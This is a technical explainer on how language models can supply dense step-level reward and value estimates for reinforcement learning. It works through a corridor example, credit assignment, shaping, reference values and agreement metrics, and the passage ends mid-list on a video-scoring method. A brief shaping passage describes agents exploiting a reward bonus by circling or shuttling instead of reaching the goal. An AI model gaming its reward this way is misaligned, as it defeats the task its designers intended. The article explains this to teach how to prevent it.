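# How language models can estimate dense reward or value signals for reinforcement learning

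## Reward, value and advantage, and why agents need feedback on single steps

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a web browser or a folder of code, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Many agents today are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their tasks have become long. Such an agent often gets one reward at the end, for success or failure, and none for the steps in between. One remedy is to have a language model judge those steps by estimating how promising a situation is or how good an action was. Reinforcement learning defines several such quantities, and we can check an estimate only if we know which one it is meant to match.

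### States, actions and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, which may involve chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), maps these terms onto a language model writing an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats a whole turn as one action. The model writes a complete response, the environment returns a result, and part of the environment's state may stay hidden from the agent.

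The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is below 1, a reward is worth more the sooner it comes. Developers commonly set γ to 1 for text generation.

For example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it can move right, stay or move left. Reaching cell 4, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one complete attempt. All other steps give a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to the goal gets its reward on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729.

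The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. Under the best policy, which always moves right, cells 0 to 3 have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In a corridor this small, one can find these values by working back from the goal. Cell 3 is one step from a reward of 1, so its value is 1, and each earlier cell has 0.9 times the value of the next. This calculation uses the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows.

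The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In cell 2, moving right leads to cell 3 and has an action value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Staying gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and moving left gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Moving right has an advantage of 0 here because the best policy already moves right.

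All of these numbers depend on the policy. If the agent moves right half the time and stays put half the time in every cell, the value of cell 2 is only 0.744. The agent then takes eight steps on average to reach the goal from cell 0, compared with four under the best policy.

| Action in cell 2 | Action value, best policy | Advantage, best policy | Action value, hesitant learner | Advantage, hesitant learner |
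|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.818 | +0.074 |
| Stay | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.669 | −0.074 |
| Left | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0.548 | −0.196 |

The actions rank in the same order under both policies, but their values differ, and under another policy the order can change too. Suppose another learner always turns back when it reaches cell 3. It never gets to the goal, so all three actions in cell 2 have a value of 0. Similarly, a chess sacrifice that wins with perfect play afterwards may be the worst move for a beginner.

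How good a step is therefore depends on which policy acts afterwards. Zhang makes the same point about credit, which is a different quantity if the continuation policy or the comparison action changes. A prompt that asks a language model to rate a step out of ten doesn't specify the policy. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to score steps, uses a strong reference policy and tests whether a method's scores rank actions in the same order as that policy's action values. This is a reasonable choice, since a strong policy's values show how the learner should eventually act, but one could also use the learner's own values, which show what will work with its current skills.

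### The credit assignment problem

A reward at the end of a task shows whether the trajectory succeeded, but not which actions were responsible. Identifying those actions is the credit assignment problem. A sparse signal scores only the outcome, and a dense signal scores the steps along the way.

GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, shows what happens with a sparse signal. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In the simple form that Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, write down, the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus that average, and every step in the attempt gets the same number. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.)

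Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the corridor from cell 0, each cut off after six steps, and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal in that time. One attempt succeeds, so the average reward is 0.25. Every step of the successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75, and every step of the others gets −0.25. If one of the failed attempts went right three times, then left twice, then stayed in place, its first three moves were the best available, but training discourages them as much as the last three, which made the attempt fail. If the successful attempt went right, then left, then right four times, training also encourages the pointless step left. If all four attempts had failed, the average and every advantage would be 0, and the agent would learn nothing.

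Each of these cases occurs in practice. In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) manually compared 100 failed attempts at OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, with successful ones. They found that 78% of the failures contained sequences of steps that also appeared in successes, and they counted 38.56% of the individual steps as valid. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes agents that retry after a failed tool call. If the final answer is wrong, the failed call and a retry that worked get the same negative advantage. Incorrect trajectories also contain more retries, so training often penalizes agents for repairing their mistakes.

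Successful trajectories also often contain flawed steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that look up documents before they answer. In the version that selected training examples by outcome alone, 40.3% of the trajectories with a correct final answer contained at least one flawed intermediate step.

*InT*, by Yang and colleagues, reports that on a selection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, more than 80% of groups contained no successful attempt at the start of training. In failed solutions, over 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so a penalty on the whole attempt also penalizes a long stretch of sound work. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located these errors, so the 60% figure depends on how accurately that model found them.

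Longer outputs make these problems worse. A hard mathematics answer may run to 30,000 tokens or more, according to Zhang, while agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes such a run to fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

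Outcome-only training still works on average, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and undeserved credit and blame tend to cancel over enough attempts. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes the return of a sampled trajectory as an unbiased but noisy estimate of the action value. Giving every token the same advantage works tolerably for short answers, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still calls outcome reward spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse". Dense signals are useful mainly because longer tasks require more attempts to average out the noise, and each attempt takes longer and costs more.

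Running an agent already produces some step-level information. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes a training signal based on whether each tool call or action executed without an error. This signal can still distinguish between attempts when all attempts in a group succeed or all fail. But a command can run without an error and still not help with the task. Measuring a step's value directly means restarting the agent from that point many times and averaging the results. In *InT*, Yang and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical for long solutions. The usual alternative is to train a separate model to predict values, but they consider how to do that well over long trajectories an open question.

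### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Reward shaping uses a guess about which states are good to give an agent extra reward for promising steps, but it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known 1998 case in which two researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

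The corridor has the same weakness if the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. Walking from cell 2 to the goal then returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. The agent can get a higher return by never reaching the goal: if it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, it collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the amount

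F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states: the agent gains for climbing and pays for going back down. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

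The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The same cancellation happens at every state between the first and the last, so only the terms for those two remain. If the potential of the goal is 0, the sum for any route to the goal is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. An endless trajectory has the same sum when γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The agent therefore earns nothing extra by shuttling back and forth.

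Each action value in the shaped task is the original value minus Φ(s). Klassen shows this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranging the result into the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the actions keep their order and the best policy stays best. The same subtraction applies to the action values of any policy, so advantages do not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from one that only rescales it, may make a worse policy look optimal unless one knows more about the task. The guarantee has conditions, such as zero potential at the end of an episode, that practical training setups can break.

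What shaping can change is the speed of learning, and that depends on Φ. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the bonuses in cell 2 of the corridor are 0 for moving right, −0.09 for staying and −0.171 for moving left, which are the advantages from the table. The agent no longer has to wait for the end of the episode, because each step brings its own verdict. (Where moves have random results, this is true only on average.)

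*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the idea circular, because one needs the solution in order to find the solution. Ng and colleagues designed their potentials by hand. In one grid world, where a move succeeded 80% of the time, they used the negative distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they estimated the remaining effort from the number of flags it already had. Such formulas require a fairly simple task and a person who understands it.

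### Why a language model might know the values

A language model could take that person's place. Its training text includes recipes, repair manuals, annotated chess games, worked proofs and software troubleshooting threads. Much of this text describes the order in which people do things and which situations mean trouble. A model trained on it may be able to tell that an agent with the right file open is closer to fixing a bug than one still searching the wrong folder, even though nobody trained it on that task's rewards. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) rely on this kind of prior knowledge when they have language models evaluate states in words. Most training methods need a single number, but they argue that such a number discards the reasons why a state is good.

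In *LLMs as Value-Function Approximators*, Muppidi (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for numerical action values in a 12 × 12 grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the far corner. The estimates differed visibly from the exact solution. He then used them as the starting values for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values and corrects it after every step. Over 30 runs, the agent learned much faster than from random starting values. Setting the starting values this way is closely related to shaping. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner that starts from Φ makes the same updates as one that starts without Φ and receives the shaping rewards instead.

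The experiment suggests that rough estimates can help, but it is weaker evidence of the model's own knowledge, because grid worlds are a textbook exercise and Muppidi's prompt included the Bellman equation. Not every rough estimate helps, either. Wiewiora notes that when an agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the task, while values that are too high keep it manageable in environments without randomness.

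In *InT*, Yang and colleagues ran a harder test on mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all of 128 attempts. They had the same model find the first error in a failed solution and write a better step in its place, then measured how often continuations from that point succeeded. Continuations from the original, faulty step succeeded 0.0713% of the time. With the model's replacement, the rate was 1.56% if the model could compare its work with a reference solution and 0.171% if it could not. Most of the improvement thus came from access to the reference solution, at least for a model of this size on problems well beyond its ability.

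Even a better model cannot always judge a step from a transcript, because the transcript may leave out information the judge needs. Zhang constructs an example in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt succeeds. These records are equally consistent with the action raising the chance of success by a half and with the action lowering it by a half. No judge can determine whether the action helped without restoring the hidden state and trying the other action, or knowing more about the environment.

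## Reference values and measures of agreement

To check a language model's score for a step, researchers need a trusted reference value and a measure of how well the two agree. They get reference values mainly from exact solutions, planners, repeated runs, human labels, and the step's position in a successful demonstration. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require, and they do not all measure the same thing.

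### Exact solutions and planners

In a small environment one can calculate the values exactly. The action values of the best policy satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that assumes the best available action at every later step:

Q*(s,a) = r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A program sets every value to 0, then applies the equation to all states repeatedly until the values stop changing. In the corridor, cell 3 gets its value of 1 in the first sweep, cell 2 gets 0.9 in the second, and cell 0 gets 0.729 in the fourth. Replacing the maximum with an average over another policy's choices gives the exact values of that policy.

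Computing exact values takes almost no time for Muppidi's 12 × 12 grid. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. For example, 30 on-off switches have more than a billion combinations, and nobody can list every state of a web browser or a folder of code. Exact values are available mainly for puzzles and grid worlds, whose solutions a language model may have seen in training.

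A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, can handle larger environments because it does not have to visit every state. If it finds that the goal is d steps away, the result of every move is certain, and the only reward is 1 at the goal, then the value under the best policy is γ to the power d − 1. Cell 2 is two steps from the goal, so its value is again 0.9.

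Distance is a poor substitute for value when moves have random results. Suppose a safe route takes three steps, while a shortcut takes two but fails half the time and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the goal, the shortcut has a value of 0.45 and the safe route 0.81. Distance also differs from value when γ is 1, the common setting for text generation, because every state from which the best policy is sure to reach the goal then has the same value, regardless of distance.

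### Repeated runs

For most tasks, the reference value of a state is a Monte Carlo estimate, the average return of repeated runs from that state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ is 1, this average is the share of runs that succeed. It estimates how likely the policy that produced the runs is to succeed from that state.

The average of K runs is a noisy estimate of the true chance of success θ, with a variance of θ(1 − θ)/K. *VinePPO* (2024), a study of credit assignment in mathematical reasoning, used the average of 256 runs as its reference. Its variance is at most about 0.001, so the typical error is at most about 0.03. With eight runs, the typical error can reach 0.18.

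An error of that size can reverse the order of similar actions. If two actions have true chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5, and each is run eight times, the worse action scores higher 25% of the time and the two tie another 18% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore often disagree with the reference, and a researcher could mistake this for a fault in the judge. With 256 runs each, the order is wrong only about 1% of the time.

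Noisy reference values are also a problem as training targets. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that a second batch of runs from the same step could produce a different number of successes, so a model that learns to reproduce the observed success rate may be fitting noise. It recommends treating the result as a count, such as three successes in eight trials, rather than as the true probability.

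More runs reduce the noise but take more compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that generating eight completions for each of nearly a million solution steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or more than two and a half years on a single one. Checking fewer states reduces the number of runs. *TPPO* (2026) estimates values only at fixed relative positions along each answer, and cautions that these are sampled estimates, not exact values.

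Repeated runs also require returning to the same state. This is easy for a mathematics solution, where the state is text, but an agent cannot unsend an email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* argues that long interactions, irreversible actions and random feedback make both repeated runs and human labelling infeasible at scale for agents.

Some researchers take the maximum of the runs instead of the mean. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe a common version in which a step gets the label 1 if at least one run succeeds and 0 otherwise. This label shows whether the policy can succeed from that step, but not how reliably. With eight runs, a step from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time gets the label 1 in 57% of cases.

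In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) use the maximum over a tree of attempts by agents that shop on a simulated website or do simulated household tasks. They work backwards from the final rewards, giving each action the value of its best explored continuation. To limit computation, they branch only in the first few steps and stop expanding branches that end with no reward. The result approximates the action values of the best policy, but it is too low wherever the search missed a better continuation. In an environment with randomness it can also be too high, because taking the maximum favours lucky runs.

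Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, also search a tree but average the returns. Their search devotes more runs to promising branches. They acknowledge that a limited search may not find the true action values, but argue that its estimates still help distinguish winning actions from losing ones.

### Human labels and time in a demonstration

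People can label a recorded attempt without rerunning anything, but the work is slow and requires judgement. For *RoboValue*, a benchmark for models that score robot videos, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled the test recordings by hand, marking where each subtask started and ended, when an error began, and when it became clear whether the robot had recovered. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark only when a correction starts, because annotators may disagree about where the whole episode of error and recovery begins and ends.

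In mathematics, human labels usually record whether a step is correct, which is not the same as its value. Xie and colleagues compared human labels from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions marked step by step, with labels from repeated runs in which a policy model finished the solution (1 if any run succeeded). Across seven policy models, the two kinds of label agreed on only 61% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did no better, with a 32-billion-parameter model reaching 63.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reaching 65.5%.

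Xie and colleagues treat the disagreements as noise. A policy may correct a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one, and they hold that a step's correctness should not depend on which policy continues the solution. When they used a language model to identify runs that succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted those runs as failures, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71%.

A wrong step still has a high value if the agent usually recovers from it. Some of the disagreement between human labels and repeated runs therefore arises because they measure different things. Human labels are the better reference for a judge that should find mistakes, and repeated runs are better for one that should predict success.

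The easiest reference value to obtain is the fraction of a demonstration that has elapsed. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the value at step t of an expert demonstration with T steps as t/T, so it rises evenly from 0 to 1. This requires only recordings of people or robots doing the task well, without labels or extra runs.

The definition assumes steady progress. In the previous section, one successful attempt at the corridor went right, then left, then right four times. It was in cell 0 at the start and again after two moves, so the definition gives that cell a value of 0 the first time and 0.33 the second. Real demonstrations have the same problem. As Qin and colleagues note, people who operate robots often grasp an object badly, misalign it or need several attempts, and time-based labels count all of this as progress.

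### How the reference policy can reverse the order

Each of these references, except correctness labels, depends on a policy. Exact solutions and shortest distances to the goal usually correspond to the best policy. The mean of repeated runs reflects the average performance of the policy that produced them, while the maximum is closer to that policy's best performance. Time in a demonstration depends on the demonstrator's policy.

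A small change to the corridor shows how much this matters. Suppose cell 0 now contains a prize of 0.5, and reaching it also ends the episode. The best policy still heads for the goal, so its action values in cell 2 do not change. But for an agent that has only ever found the small prize and always moves left, going right from cell 2 is worth 0.9³ × 0.5, or 0.365, because the agent then needs three more moves to reach the prize.

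| Action in cell 2 | Action value, best policy | Action value, agent that always moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.365 |
| Stay | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Left | 0.729 | 0.45 |

The two references rank the actions in opposite orders. A language model that ranks right first, stay second and left third therefore gives the same order as one reference and the reverse of the other.

The choice between the mean and the maximum over runs can have a similar effect. Suppose a cautious action earns 0.6 in every run, while a bold action earns 1 in a third of the runs and 0 in the rest. The cautious action has the higher mean (0.6 against 0.33), but the bold action has the higher maximum (1 against 0.6). An agreement score therefore means little unless the reader knows which policy generated the runs and how their results were combined into the reference value.

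### Measuring agreement

Suppose a language model rates the three actions in cell 2 of the original corridor out of ten, giving 8 to right, 8 to stay and 3 to left. The reference values are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The ratings correctly put left last but tie right and stay.

**Spearman's rho** is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Counting from the lowest, the reference ranks are 3, 2 and 1. The model's two equal answers share the average of ranks 2 and 3, so its ranks are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean rank of 2 gives 1, 0 and −1 for the reference, and 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the model. Then

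rho = (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / √(2 × 1.5) = 0.866

where 2 and 1.5 are the sums of the squared differences on each side.

**Kendall's tau-b** counts pairs. Three actions form three pairs. The model orders two of them as the reference does (right above left, stay above left), reverses none and ties one. Tau-b takes the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, then divides by the square root of the number of pairs untied in the reference times the number untied in the model's answers:

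tau-b = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.816

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in the right order. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. With two of three pairs in the right order and one tied, accuracy is 0.833 if the tie counts as half, 0.667 if it counts as an error, and 1 if it is left out. Liu and colleagues count ties as errors when they test whether successful robot runs end with higher scores than failed ones. A scorer that gives every run 0.5 gets 0% on their test, while random scores get about 52%.

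**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the estimate and the reference. It requires both to be on the same scale. Dividing the model's answers by ten gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, which miss the reference by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.429, or 0.18 on average. A small error does not guarantee a useful order, as two other sets of answers show:

| Answers for right, stay, left | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b | Pairwise accuracy | Mean absolute error |
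|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 3 | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.18 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 8, 8, 8 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The model that answers 8 to everything has the smallest error, but its answers cannot help an agent choose. An agent that followed the answers 3, 2 and 1 would take the best action every time, even though those answers have the largest error. Rank measures therefore suit a judge that has to pick between actions. The size of the scores matters when a training method adds them to the reward or subtracts one score from another.

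**Calibration** applies to scores that can be read as probabilities. A model is calibrated if the agent succeeds from 80% of the states the model scores at 0.8, and likewise for other scores. If the agent succeeds from only 60 of 100 states scored at 0.8, the model is overconfident by 0.2 on those states. Checking calibration takes relatively little compute, because one run from each state is enough if there are many states. But a calibrated model can still be uninformative. For example, if an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a model that always outputs 0.3 is calibrated.

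### Actions within a state and steps across states

Researchers can apply all of these measures to scores for the possible actions in one state, or to scores for steps from different states or tasks. An agent choosing its next action needs to rank the actions available in its current state. A high correlation across states does not show that a model can provide this ranking.

Suppose a model scores each action in the corridor's three cells by cell number alone, so every action in cell 2 scores 2. Across the nine actions, its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the best policy's action values, because actions near the goal are generally worth more. But it ties all three actions within each cell, so it gives the agent no guidance. Calculating the correlation separately for each state and then averaging avoids this problem. The average needs many states, because the correlation for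 three untied actions can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

*VinePPO* found this gap in a value network, a separate model trained to predict the policy's returns. The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which researchers normally take as a sign of good training. The study then sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, the network did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. Much of the variation in returns probably comes from some problems being easier than others, and a network can learn to recognize an easy problem without learning which step to take next.

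*VinePPO* replaces the value network with averages of nine fresh runs, which picked out the best step much more reliably than the network did. Q-alignment, the measure in the benchmark by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, also concerns how actions are ranked.

### Value-order correlation and the clock

Value-order correlation (VOC) is Spearman's rho between a model's scores for the steps of a single attempt and the order of those steps in time. Ma and colleagues introduced it to test vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, on many robot tasks. Values should rise from start to finish in an expert's recording, so a good model should score close to 1. VOC needs no labels beyond the order of the frames, so they were able to check 1,000 recordings from 50 datasets.

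However, a program that scores each step by its number, without looking at the task, also gets a perfect VOC of 1. The true values can score lower. In the corridor attempt that went right, left and then right four times, the six states before the goal have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Their VOC is 0.853, because they correctly fall when the agent steps back.

Ma and colleagues found that vision-language models shown the frames of a video in order often produce steadily rising estimates of task progress, whatever happens in the video. They therefore show the model the first frame and then the others in random order, so that it has to estimate progress from the images.

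Liu and colleagues test for the problem directly by playing a successful recording forwards and then backwards. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. Their Cycle-VOC averages the correlation with the correct direction in each half, so scores that simply rise with time get 1 and −1, which average to 0. TOPReward, a method that reads off how likely a model is to confirm that the task is complete, had a VOC of 0.936 in its larger version but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.253. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.985 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.962, so only it reliably lowered its scores when the recording played backwards.

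The same weakness appears with ordinary mistakes, which are a less artificial test than playing a video backwards. Qin and colleagues checked whether models give a higher value to the moments before a mistake than to the moment when the robot has to start correcting it. Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos, had the highest VOC of the four methods they tested, at 0.994, but did worst on this check, scoring the earlier moments higher only 8.6% of the time. Their own method had almost the same VOC, 0.987, and scored the earlier moments higher 74% of the time, although they had trained it on exactly this kind of comparison.

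VOC also varies with the recordings. Robometer scored 0.994 in that test, 0.861 in the one by Liu and colleagues, and 0.780 in a third, by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. VOC scores from different sets of recordings are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods.

Kwok and colleagues also measured VOC for coding agents on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks carried out by typing terminal commands. They sampled 500 pairs of successful and failed attempts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each prefix, meaning the attempt up to a given step. The average VOC was 0.848 for the successes and 0.769 for the failures. They interpret the 0.079 gap as a sign that failed attempts make limited or inconsistent progress, and describe the scores as a calibrated estimate of progress.

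The figures do not support a claim that strong. VOC cannot show calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, and it would be the same if they all lay between 0.50 and 0.51. A VOC of 0.769 on failures means that the scores mostly kept rising even in attempts that ended in failure. Some of that rise may be justified, since failed attempts often contain many sound steps, as Chen and colleagues found for desktop tasks. But a model that partly tracks the length of the transcript would produce the same pattern. Comparing prefixes with the same number of steps from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task could separate these explanations. A model that only counted steps would give both prefixes the same score, but in the one example that Kwok and colleagues plot, the successful attempt's scores rise and the failed one's stay low.

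## Asking a model to write down a score

The simplest way to get a dense signal from a language model is direct elicitation, which means describing a state, an action or a step and asking for a number. The number's meaning depends on the prompt. A score of 7 out of 10 may mean that the last step was good, that the agent will probably succeed, or that 70% of the work is done. Step quality, chance of success and progress can differ widely at the same point in a task.

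### The parts of a prompt

A complete prompt for the corridor might be: "The agent must reach cell 4, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It started in cell 0, moved right once and is now in cell 1. It proposes to move right again. Assume it moves right at every later step and γ is 0.9. State the expected discounted reward as a number between 0 and 1." The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

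This prompt contains the task, the history, the current state, the proposed action, the policy that acts afterwards, and the meaning and scale of the answer. The history matters for a web agent, because the current page may not show which forms the agent has already submitted. It makes no difference in the corridor, where the current cell determines everything that can follow. If the prompt omits the proposed action, the model can only estimate the value of the state. Several answers are correct if the prompt doesn't say which policy acts afterwards, because the value depends on that policy.

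A precise prompt defines the right answer, but the model may still fail to calculate it, as GPT-4o did with Muppidi's detailed grid-world prompt. Prompts for realistic tasks are usually vaguer, because nobody can write down the full rules of a website.

A prompt can also show the model what happened after the action. If the model sees only the state and the proposed action, its score is a forecast that the agent can use to choose what to do. A model that sees the finished attempt has more information, but its score comes too late to affect that choice and can only help with training or later attempts. Hindsight also changes what the score measures. If the agent moves right and then straight back, a model that sees the full record may rate the first move as pointless, even though it was the best move available.

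### Reward, value and progress

A prompt can ask a model for a reward (did this step help?), a value (how promising is this state?) or progress (what share of the task is done?). The table gives the correct answers for the corridor attempt that went right, then left, then right four times. It uses each step's advantage under the best policy as an exact version of "did this step help?"

| Move | New cell | Advantage of the move | Value of the new cell | Share of the distance covered |
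|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Left | 0 | −0.154 | 0.729 | 0% |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Right | 4 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Even the first column can be confusing. The best moves have an advantage of 0, but a model that judges in ordinary words would probably give them a positive score.

Value and progress differ most at the start and end of a task. Progress always starts at 0%, but the starting value in this corridor is 0.729 and would be lower in a longer one. At the goal, progress is 100%, but the value is 0 because no further reward can follow. The two also differ after a mistake that rules out success, as when an agent completes three quarters of a repair and then destroys the only spare part. It has still done most of the steps, but it can no longer finish the repair.

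Researchers define progress in several ways. Ma and colleagues use the share of time elapsed in an expert demonstration, while others use physical distances or interpolate between the main steps of a demonstration. After the fourth move in the table, for example, the agent has covered 50% of the distance and used 67% of the time. A prompt that asks for a "completion percentage" does not specify which definition to use, so some apparent numerical errors may come from the model using a different one.

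### Scoring the steps of a finished attempt

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores to improve an agent without changing the weights of its model. They tested the method on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop and a forum. After each attempt, a language model reads the whole record. For every action it writes what happened, whether the action was useful, harmful or neutral, and how certain it is. It then gives a score:

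| Verdict | Certain | Somewhat uncertain | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Harmful or useless | −3 | −2 | −1 |

An action gets 0 if the model cannot tell, if the action had no real effect, or if the agent undid it immediately.

This scale measures how sure the evaluator is that a step helped, not how much it helped. A click that certainly opened the right menu gets +3, the same score as the click that completes the task. A step that may have been decisive gets only +1 if the evaluator is very unsure about it. A score of 0 covers both harmless steps and steps the evaluator could not judge.

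In the corridor attempt above, an evaluator following these instructions would probably give 0 to the first move, −3 to the move left and +3 to each of the last four moves. The method treats these scores as rewards and computes each move's return by adding the later scores, discounted with γ = 0.1, to the move's own score. The move left from cell 1 has a return of −3 + 0.3 + 0.03 + 0.003 + 0.0003, or about −2.67. The later move right from the same cell has a return of about 3.33.

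The method stores each state, action and return. When the agent next reaches a similar state, it retrieves up to ten stored cases. It estimates the state's value as their average return, which is 0.33 if the memory holds only these two cases. It estimates each action's value as the average return of the retrieved cases that used that action. Subtracting the state's value from each action's value gives estimated advantages of about +3 for right and −3 for left. The method rescales these advantages and adds them to the model's preferences among the possible actions, which makes the agent more likely to move right.

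With γ at 0.1, all later steps together can change a return by at most a third of a point, so the stored number is close to the evaluator's score for that step. The agent therefore depends heavily on the evaluator. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator that credits the wrong steps can make the agent worse.

The prompt for text adventure games instead tells the evaluator to match the scale of the game's own points and to judge each action by its full chain of consequences. This is close to asking for an action value, but the method again treats the answers as rewards and adds up later scores, this time with γ = 0.5. An action that leads to a treasure two moves later can therefore receive credit twice, through its own score and through the score of the move that collects the treasure.

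With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent using the method completed 47.0% of WebArena tasks on average over five attempts and 51.4% on the fifth. An agent without memory completed 35.6% and 36.3%, and one that read transcripts of its earlier attempts completed 41.4% and 43.0%. In the adventure game *Zork I*, the method averaged 53.0 points over 50 games, compared with 8.5 for the agent without memory and 46.8 for the strongest competing method.

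Li and colleagues also report that their memory method outperforms WebRL, which trains the model's weights, but the two methods used different models in that comparison. When both used Llama-3.1-70B and learned from the same training tasks, which were separate from the test tasks, WebRL completed 46.1% of the test tasks and the memory method 40.9%. WebRL cost about $9,900 to train, compared with $200 for the memory method. When both used a smaller Llama model and learned during the test itself, the memory method led by 33.0% to 27.3%.

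These results do not show how much the step scores contribute, because the ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) vary how the agent retrieves and uses its memories but keep the evaluator's scores. Comparing against a version that stored only success or failure would measure this.

### Completion percentages for shuffled frames

Generative Value Learning (GVL), the 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, asks a vision-language model for progress. It works as follows:

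1. Reduce a video of a robot to 30 frames.
2. Describe the task, show the first frame and state that completion is 0% at this point.
3. Show the frames in random order, and tell the model that the order is random.
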